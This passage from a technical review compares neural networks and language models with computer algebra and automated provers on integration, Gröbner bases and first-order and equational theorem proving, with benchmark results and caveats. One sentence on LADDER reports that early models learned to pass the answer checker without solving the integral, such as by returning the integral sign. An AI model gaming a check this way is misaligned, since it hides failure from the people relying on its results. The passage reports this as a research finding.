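Forward problems averaged 19 tokens and their answers 50, while backward problems averaged 70 tokens and their answers 21. Lample and Charton used only backward problems in the comparison with Mathematica. They left out the forward ones because a computer algebra system had already solved them all. That was reasonable, but it meant the test consisted almost entirely of long functions with short integrals.

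A network trained only on backward problems solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones, even with 50 candidate answers per problem. One trained only on forward problems solved 96.2% of new forward problems and 17.2% of backward ones. The researchers concluded that a network trained on backward data learns that integration shortens expressions, which is wrong for forward data. A network trained on all three kinds of data solved 94.3% of forward problems. The network can therefore learn both kinds of problem, but only if its training data include both.

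In *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, Davis (2019) called the result impressive but much overstated. In his view, it covered only enormously complex functions of x whose integrals are much smaller and contain no constants other than the integers from −5 to 5. He thought it "essentially certain" that the network could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), because its training data contained no symbol like a. The data also lacked problems that need simplifying first, such as integrating sin²(e^(eˣ)) + cos²(e^(eˣ)), which always equals 1 and so has the integral x. Charton told Davis that the system did no simplification at this stage and could not have solved such problems.

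The most serious of these objections concerns functions with no elementary integral. Differentiating e^(x²) gives the backward problem 2x·e^(x²), but e^(x²) itself has no elementary integral. The network always writes an answer, so it would be wrong here, while Mathematica would give up, time out or use a special function. Davis argued that on a test of random complicated functions, Mathematica would win by an enormous margin if wrong answers counted as worse than none. The published scores treat a timeout and a wrong answer alike, although Shafiq and colleagues point out that wrong answers should come only from the network.

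The test problems also closely resembled the training problems. Shafiq and colleagues cite an analysis in which up to 74% of the test expressions differed from a training expression only by a constant or a sign. A high score on such problems is weak evidence of how the network would handle unfamiliar functions.

Mathematica's score also varies a lot between tests. *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021) reports 98.30% for Mathematica and 99.79% for eight networks whose answers a program checks by differentiation. Different versions or time limits may explain part of Mathematica's rise from 84%, but the networks' lead shrinks from 15 percentage points to 1.5, so its size probably depends mostly on the choice of problems.

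### Wrong answers to easy problems

If the network had learned the rules of integration, it should solve problems that differ from its training examples only in their numbers. Welleck, West and colleagues tested this in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021), using the version of the original trained network that had learned from all three generators. They began with basic functions and whole-number coefficients up to 100, a range the training data covered well.

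The network integrated 26x⁴² correctly as (26/43)x⁴³, but for 88x⁴² it wrote 8x⁴³. Its first answer was wrong on 45.5% of problems of the form kx⁴² and on 28.2% of those of the form k₁cos(k₂x). It made no errors on kx, where it only had to divide by two, or on k₁ln(k₂x), where it could copy the coefficients into a fixed template. It seems to have learned division by particular numbers but not the general rule. It could fail even on constants. For −104, whose integral is −104x, it wrote x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625.

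Sums were harder still. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a program that can integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ should have no trouble with x²⁰⁹ + x⁷⁶⁴. The network integrated both powers correctly but gave x²⁰⁵/205 for their sum. Welleck and colleagues built such sums only from functions that the network had already solved:

| Functions in the sum | Wrong first answers, powers of x | Wrong first answers, validation problems |
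|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 79.2% |

The validation problems came from the same generators as the training data, and the researchers kept them short so that the sums would not be unusually long. Length also caused errors. The first answer was wrong 1.6% of the time on functions with up to 15 operators, as in training, but 59.2% of the time with a limit of 35.

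Better search would not have fixed most of these errors. On one set of forward problems that the network got wrong, it gave the correct answer a lower probability than its own top answer in 91.6% of cases, so a perfect search for the most probable answer would still have returned a wrong one. The network's confidence also did not indicate whether it had found a correct answer. On a set of simple exponential functions, the top candidate had an average probability of 94% when none of the 500 candidates was right and 92% when at least one was.

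Checking more candidates helps but takes longer. For 3,000 of the sums of powers, SymPy took about five minutes to check one candidate per sum and more than two hours to check 50 per sum. The network still failed on about 90% of sums of three or four powers.

### Risch's algorithm and Rubi's rules

Computer algebra can prove that a function has no elementary integral. In the 1830s Joseph Liouville showed that an elementary integral, if one exists, must have a particular form. Robert Risch turned this result into an algorithm around 1970.

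By Liouville's theorem, any elementary integral of e^(x²) must have the form r(x)·e^(x²), where r is a ratio of polynomials. Differentiating this and dividing by e^(x²) gives r′ + 2xr = 1. If the denominator of r were zero at some point, r′ would grow faster there than 2xr and the two could not cancel, so r must be a polynomial. But then 2xr has a higher degree than r′, so r′ + 2xr has degree at least one and cannot equal 1. Therefore e^(x²) has no elementary integral.

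Risch's algorithm applies this kind of reasoning to much more complicated functions. It has to decide whether given expressions equal zero, but Daniel Richardson proved in the late 1960s that no program can do this for all elementary expressions. As Davis notes, whether a function has an elementary integral is therefore undecidable in general. According to Lample and Charton, a complete description of the algorithm takes more than 100 pages and no current system implements all of it, so a system that returns no answer may just have reached a case that its programmers left out.

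As Shafiq and colleagues describe, Maple tries up to 12 methods in a fixed order until one succeeds, and some later networks only choose among such methods.

Rubi, a rule-based integrator, instead applies thousands of handwritten rules. One rule gives the integral of xᵐ as xᵐ⁺¹/(m + 1) whenever m is not −1. That rule covers x⁴², x²⁰⁹ and every other such power, and the sum rule covers sums of them. The trained network was unreliable on exactly these problems. The weakness of a rule system is that it can't integrate a function that matches none of its rules until someone writes the missing rule.

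Rubi also comes with more than 72,000 test integrals. Shafiq and colleagues suggest them as a possible independent test for networks, because no community benchmark exists. This test would avoid the backward generator's bias, but Rubi would have an advantage on problems its developers collected.

### Networks that write Gröbner bases

Training examples for integration are easy to generate by starting with the answer and differentiating it. Researchers first had to invent a comparable way to generate examples for Gröbner bases, which are simplified forms of polynomial systems. In *Learning to Compute Gröbner Bases* (2023), Kera, Ishihara and colleagues were the first to train transformers to write such bases directly.

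They start from a random basis in a particularly simple form, where one equation involves only the last variable and the others express each remaining variable in terms of it. With two variables, this could be y² − 1 = 0 and x − y = 0, which has the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1). They then disguise the system by adding multiples of equations to one another. Adding x times the second polynomial to the first gives

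f₁ = x² − xy + y² − 1,

and adding y times f₁ to x − y gives

f₂ = x²y − xy² + y³ + x − 2y.

The network receives f₁ and f₂ and has to recover y² − 1 and x − y. Both steps are reversible, so the solutions stay the same. Producing 1,000 five-variable examples took about eight seconds, while computing the same bases from the input polynomials took 164 to 1,411 seconds, depending on the algorithm.

The networks found the exact Gröbner basis for 86.5% to 93.7% of test systems with two to five variables when the coefficients were fractions. When the coefficients were whole numbers modulo 31, which wrap around like hours on a clock, the success rate was only 28.6% to 51.1%. The networks often found the correct terms but gave some of them the wrong coefficients. Kera and colleagues made the larger systems sparser to keep the inputs short, so the accuracy at five variables does not show that difficulty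 stays constant as systems grow. They accept that transformers cannot compute Gröbner bases efficiently in general, and aim only at restricted classes of problems.

Input length was the main obstacle to handling larger systems. Seven dense equations of degree ten in five variables could take 147,147 tokens, and ordinary attention compares every token with every other. In *HATSolver*, Malhou, Perret and Lauter (2025) reduced the number of comparisons by applying attention in stages, first within each term, then among the terms of a polynomial, and finally among the polynomials. They also trained the network on progressively harder systems, and reached 13 variables, with coefficients modulo 7.

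At that size the network solved many more test systems than two standard symbolic solvers, STD-FGLM and Msolve, which had two hours per system. The density in the table refers to one of the matrices that disguise the basis:

| Density | Network | STD-FGLM | Msolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52.5% | 33.5% | 32.8% |
| 60% | 49.5% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 4.6% |

The network took four to five minutes per system, not counting training. This is an advantage on these problems, but the reservations about integration apply here too. The backward generator produced both the training and test systems, and every system has a basis in the same simple form. When Malhou and colleagues trained a network only on systems with 90% density, it solved 34% of new systems at that density and about 14% of those at densities of 40% or less.

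When the symbolic solvers fail, they usually time out, whereas the network returns a wrong basis for roughly 40% to 50% of systems. The network gets about 99.8% of individual tokens right, but a basis has so many tokens that a large share of its answers still contain an error.

### Checking an answer without knowing it

Integrals are easy to check by differentiating. No program can test equality in every case, but simplification or numerical comparison usually shows whether the derivative matches the original function. A network that generates 50 candidate answers to the same problem can therefore be useful even if 49 are wrong.

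A claimed Gröbner basis is harder to check. We can easily test whether a set of polynomials is a Gröbner basis of some ideal, and we can test whether the original polynomials are combinations of those in the claimed basis by dividing and checking that the remainder is zero. Passing both tests shows that every solution of the claimed basis solves the original system, but the original system may have other solutions.

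Suppose the network output y − 1 and x − 1 for the example above. This is a valid Gröbner basis, and dividing f₁ and f₂ by it leaves no remainder because both are zero at (1, 1). The answer therefore passes both tests, but it omits the solution (−1, −1). The set containing only the constant 1 passes both tests for every system, even though it would mean that the system has no solutions.

The missing test is whether each claimed polynomial is a combination of the original ones. For the correct answer, x − y = f₂ − y·f₁, and anyone can confirm this by multiplying out. But the network doesn't supply the multipliers, which can be extremely large. The usual test is to compute a Gröbner basis of the original system, which is the work the network was supposed to save. Shafiq and colleagues say faster checks will need new research in computer algebra.

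Both Kera and colleagues and Malhou and colleagues could score their networks because they had generated the answers first. Someone with a new system has no answer to compare with and cannot easily tell whether the network's output is correct, so an accuracy of 61% is much less useful than it would be for integrals. A wrong basis might still help if its leading terms are right, since Kera and colleagues note that some exact algorithms run faster when given these terms in advance.

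### Language models on integrals since 2025

Unlike these specialized networks, which produce the integral in one go, general language models write out intermediate steps and can apply a named rule, such as substitution.

Even small models can become good at integration. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had models generate easier versions of hard integrals and learn by solving them. A program checked each answer numerically over five short intervals and accepted agreement to within 1%. A model with three billion weights improved from 1% to 82% on undergraduate integrals. A model with seven billion weights scored 73% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. People typically score 15% to 30% on that exam. The model reached 90% when the researchers also trained it on variants of each exam question before it answered. The training depended on a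 reliable check, since early models learned to pass without solving the integral, for example by giving the integral sign itself as the answer.

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) tested whether language models share the old network's weakness on altered problems. It expanded 100 university-level problems, including 30 integrals and 23 differential equations, into 35,368 variants that can be solved by essentially the same methods. A variant might replace ∫x²eˣ dx with ∫x²e^(Fx) dx, insert large numbers, or multiply part of a problem by a complicated expression equal to 1. The models' average success rate was 74.6% on the original problems but 46.8% on the whole collection. The strongest models' scores fell much less, so this brittleness does not seem to be a fixed property of neural networks.

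The same study compared models with and without the ability to run Python code. Code helped the weaker models, especially GPT-4o, but made no difference for the most advanced ones. The best models can apparently do the algebra themselves on problems of this size, though that may not hold for much longer calculations. Shalyt and colleagues also found variants that some language models solved but Mathematica, WolframAlpha and SymPy could not, and one problem that only a combination of the two kinds of system solved.

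These cases show that the two methods fail on different problems, but not which is better overall. *LADDER* compares its models with other language models and with people, and *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of definite integrals, tests nine systems, all of them language models. Several of the nine, such as Claude 3.7 and GPT-4.1, are far behind the models of late 2026.

There seems to be no fair published test of current language models against current computer algebra systems on integration. Such a test would need to use problems that neither side's developers had generated, include functions with no elementary integral, and count wrong answers separately from missing ones. It should also run the language models with and without a computer algebra system and report the cost of each. Rubi's 72,000 integrals are an obvious starting point, but they are public, so language models may have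 been trained on them. New variants like those Shalyt and colleagues generate would reduce that problem.

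## Automated provers and language models on the same logic problems

Automated provers have competed in an annual world championship, the CADE ATP System Competition (CASC), since 1996. All of them get the same problems and run on identical computers. CASC is the best evidence of how strong symbolic provers are, but no language model entered in 2026. Researchers have tested language models separately on similar problems, usually under different rules and often with models that are now old.

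### The 2026 championship

CASC-J13 took place in Lisbon on July 27, 2026, with 23 systems in four divisions, according to Sutcliffe, who organized it:

- first-order theorems
- higher-order theorems, which can also make statements about every function or every set
- unit equality, where each axiom is a single equation
- first-order non-theorems, where the prover has to show that a conjecture does not follow, for instance by constructing a counterexample

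Each system had an eight-core processor and at least 120 seconds per problem. In a run log from TPTP (2026), the limit was 180 seconds, and Vampire ran on seven cores and used a neural network in at least one of its strategies.

TPTP rates its problems from 0 (easy) to 1 (unsolved), and the contest uses those between 0.21 and 0.99. The organizers delete the comments, shuffle the axioms and reverse some equations so that no prover benefits from how a file is written. They prefer new problems until these make up half of a category, and they release the new ones only after the contest has started. A solved problem counts toward the ranking only if the system also outputs an acceptable proof or model.

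Vampire won all four divisions, "by a wide margin" according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026), the announcement by the faculty where much of its development takes place. Vampire had also won every division in 2025, and TPTP's results for that year give the margins:

| Division in 2025 | Vampire 5.0 | Runner-up | Vampire's average time per solved problem |
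|---|---|---|---|
| First-order theorems | 455 of 500 | E, 364 | 6.6 seconds |
| Higher-order theorems | 449 of 500 | E, 395 | 6.4 seconds |
| Unit equality | 263 of 300 | Twee, 258 | 14.2 seconds |
| Typed first-order non-theorems | 110 of 150 | iProver, 86 | 1.3 seconds |

The lead was large for first-order theorems but only five problems for unit equality. There, Twee, a system built for equations, solved seven problems that no other system solved.

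Only 43 of the 500 first-order theorems were new that year. Vampire solved 33 of them (77%), compared with 92% of the older ones. E solved 37% of the new theorems and 76% of the older ones. The new problems may have been harder, but developers also tune their provers on the TPTP library. E's developers evaluated about 1,615 search strategies on versions of the library and kept 420. A prover then runs a selection of strategies, called a portfolio, on each problem.

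This tuning and engineering matter a great deal. In 2026, Olivier Roland entered a new prover, mrs, which uses the same general saturation method as Vampire. In Roland's own tests on problems like those of 2025, mrs solved 143 of 500 first-order theorems, while Vampire 5.0.1, which went on to win in 2026, solved 443.

### Progress since 2009

Every year the organizers also run a version of Prover9 unchanged since 2009. In 2025 it solved 119 of the 500 first-order theorems, about a quarter as many as Vampire. Both ran on the same computers, so faster hardware does not explain the difference.

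Part of the fourfold gap between Prover9 and Vampire comes from parallel computing, since Prover9 uses one core and Vampire can use all eight. But Vampire solved 183 problems within one core's worth of processor time, which is still well above Prover9's total. The contest also leaves out problems that most provers can solve, which hurts Prover9. Vampire already won this division in 2009, so Prover9 was not the best prover even then. The gap therefore overstates how much the field has improved, though the improvement is clearly large.

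Changes from one year to the next are much harder to interpret. In TPTP's 2024 results, Vampire 4.9 solved 471 first-order theorems and the previous version solved 370. Developers can submit a new version before the contest, and any problem it is the first to solve then becomes eligible, which favors the new version over the old one. In 2025, however, the older Vampire 4.9 solved more problems than the new version, 466 to 455.

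### Why the contest has no language models

Entrants submit their provers as software packages that run on the organizers' machines. A second run must reproduce the result, and the prover may not store information about individual contest problems or their solutions. Machine learning is allowed only if it generalizes to new problems.

A leading language model is far too large to run usefully on an eight-core machine with a three-minute limit. Its training text probably includes much of TPTP and the public collection of solutions, so its developers would struggle to show that it had stored none of them. A language model could in principle enter CASC's unranked demonstration division, where entrants may supply their own computers. But for now the contest only shows which symbolic prover is best.

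### Language models on first-order theorems

The most direct test on TPTP problems is now quite old. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Advanced Mathematical Reasoning for LLMs via First-Order Logic Theorem Proving*, collected 447 theorems, 324 of them from TPTP, and had models try to prove them in Lean. With up to ten attempts per theorem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proved one theorem (0.2%), and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, proved 4.2%. Prompting the models to try different combinations of axioms, and linking each error message to the part of the proof it concerned, raised these scores to 10.1% and 8.3% respectively.

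These scores are very low, but they aren't comparable to Vampire's 455 out of 500. The problems were different, and a language model had translated them into Lean and removed axioms it classed as unnecessary. The models also had to write valid Lean code, while a prover uses its own format. The researchers compared several ways of prompting models and did not run a classical prover as a baseline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so its score is little evidence of how well the models of late 2026 would do.

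By 2025, newer language models had already caught up with automated provers on easier problems. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested models from three periods on "steamroller" problems, which are short logic puzzles. Models from September 2024 were mostly no better than GPT-4 from December 2023, but the reasoning models of June 2025 were almost perfect. Much smaller models did about as well with a fraction of the computation when they passed the problem to Z3, an SMT solver. The study describes the puzzles as toy examples that an SMT solver could solve very easily, so the two methods now differ on them only in how much computation they use.

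### Proving that one equation implies another

The clearest comparisons come from problems about magmas. A magma is a set with one operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements to give an element of the set. The operation need not obey familiar rules, so x ◇ y may differ from y ◇ x. The task in each problem is to determine whether a magma that satisfies one equation for all its elements must also satisfy another.

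Kissas (2026), in *Rózsa*, gives the hypothesis

x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ w) = x

and the target

((a ◇ b) ◇ c) ◇ d = a.

The hypothesis can't simplify the target directly. It applies only where the right-hand operand has the form (y ◇ z) ◇ w, and every right-hand operand in the target is a single letter. A prover therefore applies the hypothesis to a copy of itself. Consider the expression

x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ ((q ◇ r) ◇ s)).

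Applying the hypothesis to the whole expression gives x. Applying it only to the part (y ◇ z) ◇ ((q ◇ r) ◇ s) reduces that part to y ◇ z, so the whole becomes x ◇ (y ◇ z). The two results must be equal, so x ◇ (y ◇ z) = x. Applying this shorter law to x ◇ (y ◇ (q ◇ r)) in the same two ways gives x ◇ y = x. Each use of this law deletes a right-hand operand, so three uses reduce the target's left side to a.

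Problems like this suit provers well. There is only one axiom, so the search starts small, and there is no library of earlier theorems to search or remember. Matching two expressions is exact and takes a program microseconds, and the program keeps every equation it derives. A language model's knowledge of mathematics helps little here, because the laws are arbitrary and the intermediate expressions don't resemble those in textbooks.

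Provers are less dominant when problems come from a large library. The 2025 contest also included 1,000 goals exported from the proof assistant Isabelle, and Vampire 5.0 solved 434 of them, although it had less time there. Familiar definitions clearly help models trained to write Lean proofs. *TaoBench* (2026) compared problems that use definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library, with versions that use the mathematician Terence Tao's own definitions. On the Mathlib versions, the specialized Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and several smaller specialized models beat the general-purpose models. On Tao's versions, the general-purpose models did about as well as Goedel-Prover or better, even though their scores also fell.

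### Results on 22 million implications

The Equational Theories Project listed 4,694 short laws of this kind and determined which imply which others, across 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws. In *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (2025), Vampire proved 8,173,585 implications and refuted 13,854,295, leaving about a thousand unsettled. Vampire settled 99.9% of the total with a limit of 500 million processor instructions per attempt, which typically takes well under a second.

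In 2026 the SAIR Foundation ran a contest on implications between such laws. Each answer had to include a proof or a counterexample that Lean accepted. Kissas's program Rózsa solved 199 of the 200 official problems but finished only sixth. It tries small counterexamples and short proofs first, then derives new laws as in the example above. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes another symbolic program, which solved all 1,889 public problems. It could call a language model if all its other methods failed, but it never needed to. Its general proof search finished within six seconds on most of the true implications.

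Ma and colleagues warn that their results on public problems don't predict the score on hidden ones. Developers can adapt a program to problems they have seen. For example, after the solver failed on twelve practice problems of one type, the team added a table for a particular nine-element operation that provided the missing counterexamples. Such a table is a legitimate mathematical tool, but it makes the solver's score on those twelve problems a weak guide to its performance on unfamiliar ones.

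*Less Is More* (2026) argues that a model without tools has to replace proof search with pattern recognition. It also wrongly claims that no sound and complete proof procedure exists for true implications in general. As Kissas explains, Birkhoff's completeness theorem guarantees that every true implication has a finite proof using ordinary equational steps, so a systematic search would eventually find it.

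### A test of both methods on the same laws

In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) tested language models and symbolic search on the same equations, and a program checked every answer. Each problem is a law that no finite set with more than one element satisfies. The solver must either prove that the law forces all elements to be equal or construct an infinite set that satisfies it. A very simple law that forces all elements to be equal is x = y ◇ z. Since x doesn't appear on the right, a = y ◇ z and b = y ◇ z for any a and b, so a = b.

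The easy part of the test had 63 laws that force all elements to be equal. A simple program started from two elements, a and b, applied the law repeatedly to each, and stopped when the two chains met. It solved each of the 63 in under five seconds, and most of the proofs used the law three times. The language models had three attempts per law, with feedback from the checker after each one. They only had to write the chain of equations, which another program turned into a Lean proof.

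| Solver | Laws solved, of 63 | With proved lemmas as hints |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting from both ends | 63 | not needed |
| o3 | 6 | 9 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the models' failed proofs contained a step that was not an application of the law. Hints can't repair such a step, which may be why they helped so little. Results varied between runs. When the researchers repeated o3's test, it solved only one of the same nine laws again. A successful proof typically took about 50,000 tokens.

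The researchers chose these 63 laws because they had simple proofs of this kind, so the perfect score for rewriting is not surprising. The models' scores are more informative, since a chain of three or four steps is short. The experiment shows that o3 was much worse than a simple program at this task, but all three models date from spring 2025, and reasoning models have improved greatly since then. It can't show whether the best models in late 2026 are still much worse, and apparently nobody has published a comparable test of those models against a prover.

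The provers also left many laws unsolved. Of the 7,483 laws that the researchers certified as suitable, symbolic programs had failed to solve 4,141 during the initial screening. The researchers then tried eight configurations of Vampire, E and Twee, which solved another 114. The provers found 91 of these solutions within 30 seconds, and extending the limit to ten minutes added only 23. All 23 were proofs that a law forces all elements to be equal, and none was a new infinite construction.

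The language models did no better on 25 of the remaining laws. To describe an infinite set, a language model proposes a list of simpler equations, which must imply the original law without forcing all elements to be equal. For one law, o4-mini proposed y ◇ (x ◇ y) = x and x ◇ (z ◇ y) = x ◇ y. These imply the law, but they also force all elements to be equal. For any element t, the first gives y ◇ (t ◇ y) = t and the second gives y ◇ (t ◇ y) = y ◇ y, so t = y ◇ y. o3 made the same kind of mistake in 23 of its 25 final attempts. The researchers chose these laws because the provers had failed on them, so this part of the test can't show which method is better, but it does show that proof search has a serious weakness when the answer is an infinite structure.

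### Memory and meaningful names

A language model may have been trained on a published problem and its solution. CASC's shuffling offers little protection against this, because the listed changes do not include renaming symbols. A name such as "subset" or "inverse" could help a model retrieve the relevant theorem, while most provers would find the same proof if the symbol were called "f17".

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on problems whose symbols have no outside meaning. On one of the harder sets, o4-mini wrote correct proofs for 6% of the problems and o3 for 22%, although o4-mini had reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam. AIME answers are numbers, whereas these problems require formal proofs, so the contrast doesn't prove that o4-mini had memorized exam answers. Not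 every model struggled with abstract symbols. On an easier set, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, while GPT-4.1 scored 35%.

Newly generated problems protect better against memorization. *ALPS* can produce new laws without limit, and *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem* (2025) derives new theorems from TPTP's axioms with a saturation prover. Every theorem produced this way is certain to be true, but the method favors provers in a comparison because a prover has already derived each statement once. The forward generator for integrals had the same flaw.

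### Correct verdicts and invalid proofs

Scoring only the verdict can make a weak method appear strong. About 63% of the implications that Vampire settled in the Equational Theories Project are false, so a program that always answered "false" would score about 63% on them. Models can also reach the correct verdict through an invalid argument. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote proofs with a faulty step, yet rejected the same step when they saw it in isolation. A second pass over the proof might therefore catch some of these errors, but scoring only the verdict would miss them.

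Requiring a formal proof solves this problem but makes the result depend on the proof format. Resolution proofs are hard to convert into the step-by-step style people use. In *Case study* (2026), Claude, Vampire and E worked on a library of theorems about logic programs. The study describes the provers as "free, local, fast and reproducible", but their proofs could not go directly into the library, whereas Claude's could once the checker had accepted them. For the two main theorems, though, the researchers had to give Claude the structure of the proof. A test that accepts only human-style proofs would count many of a prover's successes as failures. Requiring Lean code penalizes models for programming errors as well as for bad reasoning.

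### Unequal computing budgets

Equal time limits would still leave the two systems with unequal computing resources. OpenAI has not published the size of o3, but if the model uses 100 billion weights per token, 50,000 tokens take about 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Five seconds on one processor core is roughly 10¹⁰ instructions, so o3 would have used about a million times as many operations to prove a law that the simple program also proved. The difference in cost would be much smaller, because each operation is far cheaper on the chips that run language models.

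More computation also helps the two methods differently. In *ALPS*, giving the provers twenty times as long settled about half a percent more of the difficult laws. Reducing o3's reasoning effort from medium to low cut the number of laws it solved to zero, so a model's score can depend heavily on how much computation its testers allow.

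## What a hybrid prover loses when its network is removed

Researchers use ablations to measure how much a neural network contributes to a symbolic program, because the program's solution to a hard problem doesn't show this. They remove the network or replace it with something simpler, then run the rest of the system on the same problems. In clause selection, the network makes a large difference, though a smaller one when the prover already runs many strategies. In olympiad geometry, a solver with hand-written rules and no network now solves more problems than the original AlphaGeometry, the best-known hybrid system.

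### How Vampire scores clauses

By default, Vampire alternates between the oldest waiting clause and the smallest one. Suda replaced this rule in 2025 with a single queue ordered by scores from a neural network, and Chvalovský and colleagues tested the method more widely in 2026. The system computes a score in four steps:

1. Vampire converts the problem into clauses, and a graph neural network processes all of them together. Each clause, term, symbol and variable is a node in the graph and has a list of numbers, an embedding. Over five rounds, every node updates its embedding from those of its neighbors.
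2. When Vampire derives a new clause, a recursive network combines the embeddings of the parent clauses with an embedding for the inference rule. The result summarizes how Vampire reached the clause.
3. Another recursive network builds an embedding of the clause's contents from its parts. For P(f(a)), it combines f with a, then P with the result.
4. A final small network takes both embeddings, along with simple properties such as the clause's age and size, and outputs one number.

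The embeddings in steps 2 and 3 generalize the old criteria, since a clause's age is essentially the depth of its derivation and its size is the number of symbols in it. The network could therefore learn something close to the default rule if nothing better existed. Symbol names don't affect the scores.

The network has about 250,000 weights and fits in a file of about one megabyte. It has to be small because Vampire can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds, and scoring them takes time away from inference. The graph network is relatively slow, so it runs only once, before the search begins. The recursive network for clause contents treats all variables alike, so r(X, Y) and r(Y, X) get the same embedding. A clause keeps its score for the whole run, so Vampire never has to re-sort the queue. Vampire also delays scoring new clauses, because it often discards them as redundant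 before it needs a score.

Even with these shortcuts, the network used about 11.6 billion of the 30 billion processor instructions allowed per attempt in Suda's tests, measured on failed attempts. But it chose clauses much better, so on problems that both versions solved, the guided version needed 5.5 times fewer selections on average. It needed more on only 7.2% of those problems.

### Learning from successful proofs

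Training alternates between proof attempts and updates to the network. When Vampire proves a training problem, it records which clauses were waiting at each selection and which of them ended up in the proof. The training program then converts the scores into probabilities. If s(C) is the score of clause C, its probability is

exp(s(C)) / Σ exp(s(D)),

where the sum runs over all waiting clauses D. The update adjusts the weights to raise the logarithm of this probability for the clauses in the proof. Suppose three clauses are waiting, all with a score of 0, and one belongs to the proof. Each has a probability of one third. If the update raises the useful clause's score to 2, its probability becomes 79%.

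Vampire then retries the problems with the updated network. It usually solves some new ones, and their proofs become further examples. The first round uses Vampire's default rule because the network starts with random weights and would guide the search poorly. On TPTP, 25 rounds took about a day and a half on a server with 128 processor cores. The method needs no human proofs, but it learns only from problems that Vampire solves in some round.

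### Problems solved with and without the network

Chvalovský and colleagues used TPTP and three collections of problems exported from the proof assistants Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. Each attempt had 32 billion instructions, or roughly 12 seconds. Both versions used Vampire's default strategy, so they differed mainly in how they selected clauses:

| Problem set | Problems | Solved without network | Solved with network | Gain |
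|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP, training problems | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 | 27.6% |
| Mizar, unseen problems | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 | 101.0% |
| Isabelle, unseen problems | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 | 24.7% |
| CoqHammer, unseen problems | 5,000 | 399 | 772 | 93.5% |

The TPTP figure is less reliable than the others because the network had trained on those same problems. Suda's earlier test held back part of the library, and the gain on those unseen problems was 20%. Gains can be far larger on training problems than on new ones. With CoqHammer, the gain was 248% on training problems and 93.5% on test problems. The test gain is fairly convincing because the test problems came from separate Coq packages, so the network had seen no closely related lemmas.

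The network also helps with hard problems. In another run, with about 39 seconds per attempt, Suda's guided Vampire solved 130 TPTP problems that were unsolved at the library's last rating, including 49 that no system had ever solved. The default strategy solved only two problems that were unsolved at that rating, each in one of five attempts.

Suda also removed the network's derivation history, clause contents and simple properties one at a time, and performance fell only slightly each time. A network with just one of the three barely improved on the default strategy.

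Another experiment removed part of the symbolic machinery instead. Vampire normally uses an ordering of terms to rule out many inferences, which keeps the number of clauses down. Chvalovský and colleagues switched these restrictions off and trained a network for the resulting strategy. The table gives the share of TPTP problems solved:

| | Without network | With network |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted inferences | 55.3% | 70.3% |
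| Unrestricted inferences | 40.4% | 61.3% |

The unrestricted prover with a network solved more problems than the normal prover without one. Good clause selection can therefore make up for the loss of a central technique in modern provers. But using the technique and the network together worked best, so the network doesn't make the technique obsolete.

### Networks that fail on other problem sets

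Over the 25 rounds, each network improved on the collection it was trained on and got worse on the others, eventually doing worse there than Vampire's default rule, which uses no network. The only exception was the TPTP network, which helped on Mizar problems. But TPTP contains 1,840 problems exported from Mizar, and a network trained without them also fell below the default.

On one TPTP problem, Vampire found a proof with the TPTP network after roughly 160 clause selections, and no clause in the proof ever ranked much below 50th in the queue. The CoqHammer network would have put one of those clauses at around position 8,000, so Vampire would never have selected it in a short run.

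Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle how each collection encodes its problems. The Mizar and Isabelle exports, for example, represent types differently, so similar mathematics can produce very different clauses. They examined individual problems but found no single explanation. If their suspicion is correct, the gains in the first table come more from adapting to export formats than from better theorem proving. The default rule is much cruder but doesn't depend on the format.

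Training one network on all four collections largely fixed the problem. The training took 17 days, and the network was no bigger than the others. On each collection, it solved between 95.3% and 101.4% as many problems as the network trained only for that collection. This approach requires examples from every source in advance, so someone with problems in an unfamiliar format may still be better off without the network.

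### Smaller gains in a full portfolio

Provers usually run a portfolio of strategies. Chvalovský and colleagues chose five strategies that solve different TPTP problems and trained a network for each. With the networks, a single strategy solved 24.0% more problems on average, but all five together solved only 13.9% more, 12,207 instead of 10,719. Different strategies already select clauses in different ways, and the networks replace some of that variety. Still, the best guided strategy alone solved 11,264 problems, more than the five unguided strategies together, in about a fifth of the time.

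They then built much larger portfolios with a program that spent 20 days searching for new strategies. It repeatedly picked an unsolved problem, tried random strategies on it, and tuned any that worked. The search produced 569 strategies without networks, which solved 12,720 problems, and 244 strategies with networks, which solved 13,195. The two sets together solved 13,247, or 4.1% more than the unguided strategies alone.

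The network matters more when time is short. After about ten seconds, a schedule that could use both kinds of strategy had solved 76.1% of the problems, 12.2% more than the 67.8% solved by one without networks. People who call a prover from a proof assistant typically wait only seconds, so the ten-second figure is probably more useful to them. The network adds little for someone willing to wait half an hour. The networks and the unguided strategies had been tuned on these TPTP problems, so neither figure measures how the portfolios would do on new ones.

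### AlphaGeometry without its language model

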